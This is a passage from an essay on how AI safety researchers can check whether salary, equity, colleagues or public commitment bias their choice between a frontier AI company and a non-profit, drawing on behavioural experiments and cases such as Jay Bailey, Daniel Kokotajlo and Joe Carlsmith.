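- The second paid 2 dollars with probability 0.8 if it was good and 0.4 if it was bad. A coin toss had decided which.

The adviser saw the result of one draw from the second gamble, and earned 15 cents for recommending whichever gamble carried the commission. An empty draw suggested that the second gamble was bad, so an adviser paid to recommend it had to choose between advising the client well and earning the 15 cents.

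When the draw favored one gamble and the commission favored the other, 79% of advisers who saw the commission first recommended the gamble that paid them a commission, compared with 62% of those who saw the draw first. All of them knew both facts before giving advice, so only the order can explain the gap. When there was no conflict, the order made little difference (89% against 86%). Showing advisers both facts on the same screen worked no better than showing them the commission first.

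Other advisers could say which fact they wanted to see first. In one group, 41% gave up 5 cents, a third of the commission, to see the commission first. In another, 30% gave up 5 cents to see the draw first. Asking to see the draw first didn't protect advisers from bias if they saw the commission first anyway. They were 9 percentage points more likely to recommend the gamble that paid them than advisers who asked for the draw first and got it.

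These results don't show that most of the bad advice was self-deception. Even among advisers who saw the draw first, 62% took the commission against the client's interest, and many of them probably just wanted the 15 cents. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also asked advisers how likely the second gamble was to be bad. After an empty draw, the correct answer is (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%. Advisers started at 50% and fell well short of that. At the average rates that Saccardo and Serra-Garcia estimated, they would have reached about 58% when the draw threatened their commission and 60% when it didn't, so the money had a small effect on what they said they believed.

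The effect could be larger for Mira. She has to judge a company's character from a few conversations, and such vague evidence leaves more room for wishful interpretation than the one clear piece of evidence the advisers had. The size of her salary may matter less than she would expect, because making the stakes 10 or 100 times larger didn't significantly change the effect of the order. But those two trials had only 275 and 110 advisers, none of whom stood to gain close to $370,000.

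### Bankers who bought houses

People who profit from a risky business may know that it is risky and keep quiet. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked for signs of this among people who worked in securitization, the bundling of mortgages into investments for sale. Securitization helped inflate American house prices before the crash that began in 2007. If these people had seen the crash coming, they would presumably have protected their own money.

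Cheng and colleagues used public records to trace every home bought or sold by 400 mid-level managers from the guest list of a 2006 industry conference, 400 financial analysts who followed other industries, and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. The managers were no quicker to sell before the crash than the other groups. In 2005 they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones more often than the analysts did, by about 7 purchases per 100 homeowners. Over the whole decade, their housing investments did worse than those of either comparison group.

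Most of the managers evidently weren't betting against the market they were paid to work in. But the study can't show that their pay made them optimistic. Optimists may have been more likely to go into the business. The managers also had more to spend, since the average income on their mortgage applications rose from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. The difference between the managers and the lawyers in 2005 was small enough to be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues also accept that a sensible person with the same information might have missed the bubble.

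The managers' sincerity is still a useful warning for Mira. Her future colleagues may be having children and planning for a long retirement, which suggests that they really expect their company to handle AI safely. She can conclude that they aren't lying to her, but they could still be wrong, as the managers were about house prices.

### Judging the job before hearing the offer

The experiments suggest a simple precaution that a job applicant can arrange for herself, which is to judge the job before learning what it pays. Saccardo suggested something similar for financial advisers when Carnegie Mellon University reported on the research, saying they might deceive themselves less if they learned about their commission later.

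Before a recruiter mentions a salary, the candidate writes a page saying how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, which job would do more to prevent it, how sure she is, and which two or three facts her answers depend on. She dates the page and sends it to a friend. After hearing the offer she can change any of the estimates, but for each change she has to name something she has learned about the work.

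Mira can no longer do this with the company's first offer, but she may have accidentally left a record. Suppose she finds a message from last spring telling a friend that safety teams inside companies probably do "a bit less good than the outside testers". That puts her below 50% at the time, and she is now at 80%. If she has since learned that outsiders can't run the experiments she has in mind, the change may be reasonable. If she can point only to pleasant calls with people who wanted to hire her, she should move most of the way back toward her earlier estimate.

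A page written before the offer will still be somewhat biased. The advisers in the experiments couldn't guess which gamble would pay them, but everyone in Mira's field knows that frontier companies pay more than non-profits. She would do better to write the page before she applies, when she has less to lose by being honest. Reading the salary in the same letter as the job description is probably no better than reading it first, since seeing both facts on one screen didn't help the advisers. She could ask a friend to open the letter and cover the figures.

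The same precaution works in later years. A month before the annual pay review, an employee can write down whether the job is still worth doing. Somebody who expects to refuse an offer can also write the page before finding out what their friends think.

### Jay Bailey's promise

In a 2026 post, Jay Bailey described what happened when he made the pay cut real. He was applying for several jobs, including one on a safety team at Google DeepMind, and wanted to know whether joining a frontier company would help prevent human extinction. He thought money was less likely to sway him than most people, but he realised that most safety researchers who join these companies probably think the same.

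As a precaution, he promised himself and several people close to him that if he joined a frontier company, he would donate any pay above what he would have earned elsewhere. He didn't believe he needed to, since he already lived well below his means and had no particular use for more money.

His interest in the frontier job dropped almost immediately, even though he had no offer yet and so no specific sum to give up. He hadn't noticed the money affecting him before, and even now he could detect the effect only by comparing how the job appealed to him with and without the money. Bailey concluded that people who believe they are indifferent to money may still be influenced by it, and he recommended the same promise to anyone considering such a job. He also said readers could ask him, even in front of other people, whether he was keeping his own promise.

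He thinks wanting to earn more is usually fine, and that giving away everything above some threshold is usually a mistake because it removes the incentive to earn. He makes an exception for jobs where the extra money comes from joining powerful people who are doing harm. He compares this to someone who leaves an animal charity for a meat producer at three times the salary, hoping to improve the producer's practices from inside. This might be the best thing they could do for animals, but they should be very suspicious of an argument for a move that would also make them rich.

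When a reader asked how joining a safety team could increase the risk, Bailey gave some of the usual reasons against working at these companies, and added that he might wrongly come to believe that making AI safe was easier than he had thought. His alternative was a job at Australia's new AI safety institute. He wrote that it is so hard to calculate which job would reduce the risk more that people easily drift towards money and status, as long as they can see some plausible way of doing good.

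### What the promise adds, and what one case can show

Bailey would probably have passed the imaginary version of the test, because he sincerely thought the money didn't matter to him. When Mira imagines earning $180,000, she still knows the company will pay her $550,000. After his promise, though, Bailey expected not to keep the extra money, and the people he had told could hold him to it. He could also compare his feelings before and after the promise, while the job itself stayed the same.

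One person's report can show that someone may feel indifferent to money and still respond to it, but not how common this is, because a person who made the same promise and felt no different would have had much less to write about. Bailey also reported that his interest dropped, not his estimate of how much good the job would do. A person who merely likes money would feel the same drop, so his account is better evidence that the money attracted him than that it distorted his view of the risk. He was also observing his own feelings, which people often explain wrongly.

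One reader proposed such an alternative explanation under his post. Handing over large donations is stressful and can feel like a loss, so Bailey may have dreaded the donations without ever having wanted the surplus. If so, a promise could overcorrect and put people off a job they would happily have done for the lower salary. Mira can check for this by comparing how she feels about earning 550,000 dollars and giving away the surplus each year with how she feels about simply earning 180,000. If only the first puts her off, she is reacting to the thought of giving the money away.

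Another reader pointed out that donated money can do good. If a useful project lacked funds and the two jobs were otherwise about equally valuable, the donations could make the frontier company the better choice. In Mira's case, 370,000 dollars a year would cover the salaries of two more researchers at the non-profit, ignoring tax and overheads. That is a legitimate reason to take the job, but it isn't one of the reasons she began with, and it holds only as long as she keeps giving. Bailey accepted that the money could do a lot of good, but said that this was abstract and didn't move him emotionally as a large salary did. This helps with the test, because Mira can count the donations without wanting them the way she wants a flat.

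If Mira makes the promise, she should first specify whether the surplus is before or after tax, whether it includes bonuses, and how long the promise lasts. She also has to mean it, because if she privately expects to drop the promise, she is still only imagining a pay cut.

### When the money is gone and other motives remain

Imagining the pay cut takes five minutes, and nobody has published a trial of this check. What people say they would do for less money is a weak guide to what they would choose, since they give up no money by answering. A "no" is therefore more informative than a "yes". If Mira says she would refuse the job at 180,000 dollars, she is probably right, because the admission is unflattering. She may say yes only because she would like to be someone who would take it.

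People's past choices are better evidence. Mira could ask herself when she last accepted less money for work she thought more useful, and how much less. The imaginary cut can also mislead someone who has worked at the company for two years, because losing two thirds of a salary would be painful whatever they thought of the work, especially with a mortgage. They should instead imagine that they had joined at the lower salary and never had the higher one.

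An honest "yes" doesn't rule out other motives. Someone who replied to Bailey while trying to join a frontier safety team had noticed that they didn't care which employer offered what, and had even offered to work for somebody as a volunteer. They were excited by the "constant rush" of feeling closer to understanding how AI works, and worried that they were becoming obsessed. That person would easily pass the lower-pay test but could still be choosing the job for a reason unrelated to safety.

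Mira can run the same test on these motives by changing one thing at a time and keeping the expected good fixed:

- For status, she imagines doing the same work at a company nobody has heard of, and being unable to tell anyone about it for two years.
- For interest, she imagines that the job consists of checking other people's test results, with no problems of her own to solve.
- For colleagues, she imagines that the brilliant people she met on her visit have left, and that equally able people she finds tiresome have replaced them.
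- For friends, she imagines that hers admire people who join the company and think poorly of those who go to the non-profit.

After each change, she reconsiders her 80% estimate. It is reasonable for her to prefer an interesting job to a dull one. But if imagining the work as boring makes her doubt that the company would act on her findings, her enthusiasm had been influencing an unrelated judgement. The last change is the most useful for testing the case against the company. If she stops believing that safety work there is "just for show" when she imagines her friends approving of it, she believed it largely because they disapproved.

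It is harder to hold the good she would do constant when the motive is enjoyment or prestige than when it is pay. Mira may do better research on problems she enjoys, and a well-known employer may give her more influence with regulators. When she can't separate the motive from the good, she should write down how much of the good depends on the motive. She might estimate, for instance, that boredom would reduce her output by a quarter. That would affect how much she achieves, but not whether the company would let her publish.

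Imagining lower pay also can't remove a motive that Mira will only acquire once she takes a job. Taking a job means taking a side, which can itself bias people, as it did the law students who argued one side of an insider-trading case. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe a similar result from Simon, Stenstrom and Read, whose participants investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or a student. Mira would have a side at the non-profit too, where her job would be to find fault with the companies' models. Whichever offer she accepts, she will have an employer to defend, which she didn't have when she wrote her page.

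## Giving up or pledging equity

Mira can choose whether to own part of the company she works for, even though she can't help caring about it. Giving up her equity could cost her far more than any of the checks described so far.

### What shares add to a salary

An employee's salary stays the same whether her company releases a model in March or keeps testing it until June, but a safety decision that costs the company money also lowers the value of her shares. Suppose Mira owns 2 million dollars of her company's shares and finds a fault that she thinks should delay a release. If a delay would lower the share price by 5%, she would lose 100,000 dollars. Her advice alone won't decide the matter, but if it makes a delay ten percentage points more likely, speaking up costs her 10,000 dollars on average, or about a week's salary.

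The people who make these decisions have much more at stake. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held more than $20 billion of its stock after it went public in November 2026. A 5% fall in the share price would cost each of them more than $1 billion. The company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or nearly $44 million each on average, though early employees surely own far more than recent ones.

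Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the share price will react to safety decisions that hurt profits. He also thought founders and employees might unite against the trustees who are supposed to protect the company's mission. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised at the listing to take as long as necessary to be confident its models are safe. He may well mean it, but sincere people can misjudge risk, and the mortgage managers who bought second homes in 2005 seem to have been sincere.

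### Small shareholdings that changed votes

Even a holding worth only a week's salary could sway Mira's judgement. In a randomized experiment, much smaller holdings changed people's political choices, even though one person's vote had practically no effect on the value of their shares.

Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo recruited about 1,300 likely voters and gave most of them Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth roughly $50 to $100 per person. The recipients had an incentive to follow the markets and trade for up to seven weeks, and they received no political messages. *Valuing Peace* (2019) reports that they became roughly 4 to 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to vote for parties that supported the peace process. They also became less opposed to concessions for peace and more aware of the economic risks of conflict.

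This is stronger evidence than most research on self-checks, because the participants made a real political decision and chance determined who got the assets. However, it doesn't show that the assets made anyone's judgement worse, since people who had ignored the economy may have learned something true about what conflict costs. Mira could likewise learn from her shares what a delay costs the company, which is worth knowing. The danger is that she would see that cost every day in the share price but have no similar measure of the harm from releasing a dangerous model.

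The experiment also tested the effect of receiving assets, not of giving them up. Someone who sells their shares after five years may keep the views they formed while holding them.

### Five things to do with the shares

Suppose an employee's shares are worth 100, in any unit, and the price falls by 10%.

| What the employee does | Personal loss | What could still bias them |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the shares | 0 | Salary, and any shares offered later |
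| Sells them all | 0 | Salary, and shares they have yet to receive |
| Makes a binding pledge of half | 5 | The half they keep, and the interests of the charities they chose |
| Makes a revocable pledge of half | 5 if they honour it, 10 if they don't | As above, plus the chance to change their mind |
| Keeps them and lives cheaply | 10 | The whole gain or loss, though they can afford the loss |

Declining equity removes the most financial incentive, provided the company doesn't make up the difference with a bonus tied to its results. Selling shares removes less because they usually vest, or are earned in instalments, over several years, so an employee who has sold everything may still be expecting another million dollars' worth. Employees who sell should do so on a schedule fixed in advance, because selling on private knowledge of a safety problem could be insider trading.

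A binding pledge usually means transferring shares to a charity or a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends gifts but can't take the money back. With a revocable pledge, the employee still owns the shares and has to decide again when it's time to hand them over. By then, they may be worth ten times as much. Jay Bailey's promise to donate his surplus pay was also revocable.

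Living well below one's means makes it easier to resign, but doesn't remove the incentive that equity creates. An employee with shares, no mortgage and two years' savings still gets richer if the company releases the model. Joe Carlsmith planned to rely partly on living below his means when he joined Anthropic. He wanted to remain comfortable with leaving, and with his shares or the whole AI industry losing value.

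### A pledge can move the stake to a charity

Some companies match employees' donations. Suppose an employee with shares worth 100 pledges half of them, and the company adds three shares for every one pledged. The employee keeps shares worth 50, and the charities get shares worth 200, of which 150 come from the match. If the price then falls by 10%, the employee loses 5 and the charities lose 20. Without the pledge, the employee would have lost 10 and the charities nothing.

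Whether the pledge reduces the conflict therefore depends on how much the employee cares about the charities. If they value a dollar for the charities at *w* times a dollar of their own, their total stake is 50 + 200*w*, compared with 100 before. The pledge leaves their stake in the share price unchanged when *w* is 0.25 and increases it when *w* is higher. This calculation leaves out other people's donations to the same charities. The employee who says equity doesn't sway him thought those donations mattered far more than his own.

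It also assumes that the company pays the match in shares. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays it in Class N common stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing, describes these shares as identical to ordinary Class A shares except in voting and conversion, so the two should gain and lose value in the same way. The charities therefore remain exposed to bad news for Anthropic until they sell.

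Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the three-for-one match applies to longer-tenured employees and that newer ones get one for one. An employee described the limits as half of a person's equity for the early group and a quarter for the later one. If Mira's company offered the newer terms, she could pledge 25 out of 100 and the company would add 25. A 10% fall would then cost her 7.5 and the charities 5, so she would still bear most of the loss.

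Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* (2025) suggested finding outside donors who had cash and wanted exposure to Anthropic's shares. An employee would exchange financial interests with a donor, so that the charity got cash immediately and the donor waited for a future sale. The plan was meant to get money to charities sooner, but it would also have removed the employee's and the charity's need for the share price to rise. Anthropic wasn't very interested at the time.

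### The pledges after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 on 18 November 2026. They closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and fell by 8.5% on the second, as Canelakes reports. An employee holding $1 million in shares at the first day's close would have lost $85,000 the next day.

About half of the staff take part in the donation programme. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about 23 billion dollars in stock, to which the company would add roughly 53 billion. NPR estimates that employees hold 232 billion, so they seem to have pledged about a tenth of what they own. Both estimates are rough, but employees seem to have kept most of their personal stake.

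Most employees can't give up all their equity yet. They could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Until then, even those who have decided to sell everything will keep most of their stake.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a share worth 112 billion dollars at the initial price. The pledges are not legally binding, and the filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Even if the founders honour them in full, they would keep 28 billion dollars, an average of 4 billion each. Pledging wealth also doesn't reduce the wish to stay in charge, and the founders could keep much of their control. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that a founder who gave away 98% of their shares could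 still help decide how to cast the controlling vote.

Investors can also transfer their stake to a non-profit. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna did this so that they wouldn't profit personally. The non-profit and whatever it funds can still gain from Anthropic's success.

Some of this money may go to organisations that evaluate the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Several other safety groups had no published policy on donations from staff at these companies. Mira should ask the non-profit who funds it and whether it holds donated shares. If employees of the companies it tests provided a third of its budget, her salary could still depend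 on the company's success even if she refused its equity.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Equity can also keep people quiet after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company asked him to sign exit papers promising not to criticise it. He refused, although he understood that he would lose the equity he had already earned, which was worth about 1.7 million dollars and, by his estimate, made up around 85% of his family's wealth.

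Journalists revealed the terms that May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI told current and former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whatever they had or hadn't signed, so Kokotajlo no longer faced losing his. In June he joined other current and former AI company employees in an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

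He expected that keeping his freedom to speak would cost him money, so money probably wasn't his reason for criticising the company. His forecasts could still be wrong, and someone who has made a well-known sacrifice may find it harder to admit later that they overestimated the danger. We also can't tell from his case how many of the people who signed would otherwise have spoken. Before accepting equity, Mira should ask for the exit terms in writing and check whether the company can cancel vested shares or stop her from selling them if she criticises it.

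### The argument over Carlsmith's equity

Adam Scholl argued in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024) that nearly everyone whose job is to warn of danger inside an AI company could lose huge sums by doing so, and that companies should pay them in cash instead of equity. Scholl also asked Carlsmith, who was going to help design the character of Anthropic's models, why he felt comfortable taking shares. Scholl thought a person in such a role should first make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune if they concluded that further training was unsafe.

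Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would largely remove it. Equity could bias his judgement, he said, or simply give him interests that differed from the world's. But he said the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could donate the money, though he also cared about security, his family, possibly having children, and the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects. Admitting this kept him from presenting a personal wish as a purely altruistic reason.

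He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. If companies paid safety researchers in cash but kept their total pay the same, the work would remain attractive. If only safety researchers had to give up most of their pay, some good people might choose to work on making models more capable instead. This is a reason for companies to change how they pay people, but a well-known researcher still has to decide what to do in the meantime.

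His plan was to accept the equity, learn more and give it up later if that seemed right. But he would then be reconsidering as a shareholder, surrounded by other shareholders. Shares one has owned for two years can also feel harder to give up than an offer of shares. Mira could reduce this problem by choosing a review date now and asking someone outside the company to hold her to it.

One possible advantage of equity, noted by a commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, is that people with shares who raise the alarm show that they mean it, because doing so costs them money. The commenter still thought that companies, given how they actually work, should pay their evaluators in cash. In the discussion of Carlsmith's move, someone suggested that the signal might work among colleagues, who would know that the speaker was losing money along with them. It would work less well on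 the public, because many people already believe that companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are.

The Anthropic employee who discounted his own equity thought that owning shares was a minor problem compared with the influence of friends and colleagues. One reader accepted that this might be true but concluded that people should still refuse the equity, and also plan for their colleagues' influence. Nobody in the exchange had measured either effect, but even if colleagues matter more, shares are much easier to give up, since someone like Mira can sell her stock without losing her friends.

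### What governments ask of officials

Governments usually set rules for when a financial interest disqualifies an official, rather than relying on officials to judge their own fairness. US criminal law forbids federal executive-branch employees to take part in particular matters that would affect their finances, or those of a spouse or minor child, unless they have an exemption or a waiver. An employee with such a conflict can sell the investment or stay out of the decision.

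Exemptions cover small holdings, such as up to $15,000 in publicly traded companies directly involved in a case. Some agencies are stricter. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, generally bars employees who have to file financial disclosures from owning any shares in drug companies. An official who has to sell may be able to postpone the capital gains tax by putting the money into government bonds or diversified funds.

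Under rules like these, an AI company employee who had a million dollars' worth of shares and pledged half to charity would still have far too much left to be allowed to judge a release. The charity's half might count as well, because the American law also covers the interests of an organisation that the official works for or helps to run. Giving shares to one's own foundation would therefore be treated differently from giving them to an unrelated hospital.

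The comparison is imperfect because officials work for the public, while Mira would work for a company that wants its staff to care about its success. But Anthropic also wants some people to have no financial stake in that success, and it describes the trustees who can appoint most of its board as "financially disinterested". If that matters for the people who oversee the company, it arguably matters as much for those who tell them whether a model is safe.

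If Mira keeps her shares, she could also step aside from some decisions, as the officials do. She could design the safety tests but let someone without equity decide whether a model has passed. That would be difficult in a company where almost everyone has shares, and she might be the most careful person available. The non-profit could supply an independent judge if it didn't hold the same shares.

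### Whether a pledge makes people careless

After pledging half her shares, Mira might feel that she had done her part and pay less attention to her other biases. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for the way doing something good makes people freer to do something worse. In an experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) found that people who first had a chance to reject sexist statements were then more willing to say that a job would suit a man better.

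The overall evidence is weaker than that result suggests. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies and found an average effect size of 0.31. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which can inflate the average. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this using two methods; one gave 0.18 and the other about zero. Blanken and colleagues had also failed in three attempts to reproduce another prominent licensing experiment, in which writing about one's own good qualities reduced giving.

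Most of these studies involved small gestures, and a costly gift might have the opposite effect. Ayelet Gneezy and colleagues (2012) found that people who had done something good at a cost to themselves tended to go on behaving well, while good deeds that cost nothing were more likely to give people a licence to behave badly. If that applies here, Mira should worry more about an easily revoked promise than about an actual gift, because the promise could make her feel generous before she has given anything away.

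The possibility of moral licensing is a poor reason not to pledge, because refusing the job could have the same effect. Someone who has turned down 370,000 dollars a year may feel entitled to skip asking whether their work at the non-profit does any good. If Mira takes the company's offer and pledges half her equity, she should still tell people that she owns the other half whenever she advises them on a release.

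## Writing out one's reasons for a critical reader

Mira can also write out her reasoning and send it to a critic before she decides, which takes a few hours and doesn't require her to give up any shares. This could help even before the critic replies, because people sometimes decide more carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to justify the decision to someone. Psychologists call this expectation pre-decisional accountability.

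It can also backfire. People who have to answer to somebody may say what that person wants to hear, or defend a choice they have already made. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that accountability is most likely to make people think self-critically when:

- They learn that they will have to explain themselves before they commit to an answer.
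- They don't know what their audience thinks, so they can't simply agree with it.
- The audience is well informed and wants an accurate answer.
- The audience judges how they reached the decision, not how it turned out.

The people Mira would normally explain herself to don't meet all of these conditions. She already knows what her friends at non-profits think of the companies. The company's recruiter may ask why she wants the job, but he is trying to fill a post and has no reason to look for flaws in her answer.

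### Explaining before and after committing

For *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition fees, nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. The others knew from the start that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The experimenters described this partner as liberal to some people and as conservative to others, and told the rest nothing about the partner's views.

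Half the people wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, and half rated the policies first. Those expecting a conversation knew that their partner would see the ratings, so giving them was a commitment. Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. For example, someone who wrote only that executions are barbaric scored 1, while someone who thought that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3.

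| Whom they expected to answer to | Wrote thoughts first | Gave ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A partner with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal partner | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative partner | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face a partner whose views they didn't know made people's thinking more complex if they wrote down their thoughts before committing to their ratings, and simpler if they wrote them down afterwards. People who had already given their ratings mostly listed reasons why they were right. People who answered anonymously wrote equally complex thoughts in either order, so commitment alone didn't cause the difference.

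People who knew their partner's views and wrote down their thoughts before rating their own position tended to move towards the partner. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers were more liberal, they averaged 5.49 when expecting a liberal and 4.37 when expecting a conservative, compared with 4.80 for those who answered anonymously. People who gave their ratings straight away hardly moved, so Tetlock and colleagues think the others used the extra time to imagine the partner's point of view. If Mira writes for friends who disapprove of the companies, she could adopt their opinion and believe she reached it through careful thought.

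These were five-minute answers about public policy, and a more complex answer isn't necessarily more accurate. Even the best group's average of 2.05 was only about halfway between a one-sided answer and one that recognised two sides. But the finding that accountability can strengthen a commitment fits an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw (1979), which Tetlock and colleagues describe. Decision-makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. If Mira had been at the company for two years, being asked at every dinner party to defend her job might make her less willing to leave it.

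### Later studies with professionals and forecasters

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019) reviewed 266 experiments published by 2016. Most of the psychological studies were done in laboratories with students. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) adapted one of Tetlock's early experiments for professional regulators, who judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Regulators who expected to explain their judgement took longer over it, remembered the facts better and were not swayed by whichever evidence came last.

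Advertising staff reacted less well to accountability. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, in which accountability sometimes led staff from real agencies to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. Mira's field has its own acceptable phrases, such as "having a seat at the table" at the companies and "not feeding the race" at the non-profits. A reader from either side might accept the familiar phrase without asking what it means in her case.

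The advice to judge the process and not the outcome also needs qualifying. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites experiments in which people who had to justify their methods put less into failing projects and gave better-calibrated probabilities than people who had to justify their results. But participants in most such experiments didn't know which methods the evaluators preferred. In an organisation with well-known standards, people can satisfy the evaluators by following those standards, whether or not the standards are any good.

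Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two approaches in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 people and up to 137 questions about world events. They judged some forecasters on accuracy, some on how well they followed good forecasting practice and explained themselves, and some on both. On an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, the combined forecasts of those judged on accuracy averaged 0.28, compared with 0.33 for those judged on process and 0.30 for both. A group that answered to nobody did worse, at 0.41, but that comparison is weak because its members had joined by a different route and had no training.

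Forecasters judged on accuracy received a new score about three times a month. Mira will make this decision once, and may never find out whether it reduced the risk from AI. Her reader therefore mostly has to judge her reasoning, but she can include one or two predictions that can be checked within a year.

### How making a case changes what people believe

Writing to convince a reader has its own danger, because people who argue for a position tend to start believing it. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied this at four international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign each team a side. The 473 debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true, and could win money for accuracy. One statement, for a debate on free movement in the European Union, was about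 how many British people saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.

After those 15 minutes, each side already gave higher probabilities than the other to factual statements that helped its own case, by an average of 7 percentage points. Debaters also grew more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win. An hour of hearing the opposing arguments didn't clearly reduce either effect, and raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. Most of the effect on factual beliefs was still there the next day.

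The gap was only about a fifth as large, in standardised terms, as the average in laboratory studies. If both sides moved equally, each shifted by about 3.5 points, which would take Mira from 80% to 83 or 84%. A shift that small wouldn't settle her decision by itself. But the effect was more than three times the average for one topic, the use of private military companies against terrorism. Mira has also spent days on her case instead of 15 minutes, and she chose her side, so writing could add to whatever bias led her to choose it.

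Being good at arguing gives only partial protection. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about the facts as the others, but were just as overconfident about their side's chances. Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to preparation: debaters come up with more arguments for their own side, then don't account for having searched harder for them. Spending as long on the other side may therefore help, which would be consistent with the firefighter experiments, where explaining a second possibility undid the effect of explaining the first. Sending a one-sided case to a critic is probably not enough, since the debaters' views stayed apart even after they heard an hour of criticism.

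### What to write, and who should read it

1. Find a reader and agree on a date to send the document, before writing it and before telling either employer which offer looks better.
2. Write down a current estimate privately. The reader shouldn't see it, so that there is no published position to defend.
3. Spend equal time on the case for each option, starting with the less attractive one.
4. Add estimates, the strongest objection to the option that now looks better, and the findings that would reverse the decision.
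5. Ask the reader for the weakest step in the reasoning, and wait for the answer before accepting or refusing.
6. Compare the final estimate with the private one. If it has moved, name the fact that moved it.

The reader should know the field well enough to spot a false claim, and Mira shouldn't know the reader's views on working for the companies. That may be difficult in a small field. She could ask a colleague to pick the reader without telling her who it is, or send the same document to two people who disagree, since she can't please both. This doesn't address whether either of them has something to gain from her answer.

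How the reader asks for an explanation probably matters too. Patil and colleagues point out that "justify/defend your views" sounds like a prosecution, while a request to help someone understand sounds like curiosity. They note that the effects of such wording still need proper study, but the writer can easily ask the reader to be curious.

Mira has to send the document before she accepts because she will have much more to defend afterwards. Once she has signed a contract and told her friends, an objection from the reader also implies that she has publicly made a serious mistake. An employee who wants to resign in protest should likewise send the reasons to a critic before posting them online. Mira already leans towards the company, so she has missed the ideal moment, but she can still avoid announcing her preference.

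Her document could be as short as this:

> I have to choose between a safety job at a frontier company, at $550,000 plus equity, and a testing job at a non-profit, at $180,000. Most of my friends would think better of me for choosing the non-profit. It publishes everything it finds, and nobody there has to help sell a model, but it had only four days with the last model it tested. At the company I would have the model for months, which two of my six planned experiments need. The company's lawyers held back three of the team's eleven papers last year. The strongest objection to the company is that my work would help it release more capable models sooner. I think the research is worth more than the time lost, but I have no measurement of either, and I notice that I stopped looking for one. I put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 10%, and I think it 60% likely that I would reduce that risk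 more at the company. If I go there, I think it 70% likely that I will have published a paper there within a year. I would choose the non-profit if the company won't put my right to publish in the contract, or if the non-profit can get a month with each new model.

A reader can check and correct these reasons. They might know that the three withheld papers were the only critical ones, or that the non-profit is about to sign an agreement for earlier access. They can also see that the document doesn't support its claim that the research is worth more than the time lost, and that the 60% depends on that claim. If the document had said only "I believe I can do a lot of good there", the reader would have had nothing specific to correct.

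Nobody has tested such a document on people choosing a job. The evidence comes from studies of policy opinions, forecasts and simulated cases, so Mira is relying on a method that has worked for other people on other kinds of questions.

### Joe Carlsmith's public explanation

The fullest public example is the essay Carlsmith published in November 2025, after about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Anthropic had hired him to help write the document on how its Claude models should think and behave. He thought this might be the best way for him to help, but wrote that he was not sure it was the right decision.

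He begins with an objection to the job itself. Most of the danger may come from AI that disobeys its instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He gives this some weight but expects the instructions to matter in other ways, some of which he can't yet foresee. He then goes through the objections to working at Anthropic at all:

- The company may do more harm than good by speeding up the race. He thinks it does more good on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be, and he thinks a person can do good inside a harmful institution.
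- People who want to restrain AI development may do better outside the companies. He supports restraint, but thinks that somebody also has to learn how to make the systems safe, and that companies can help to bring restraint about.
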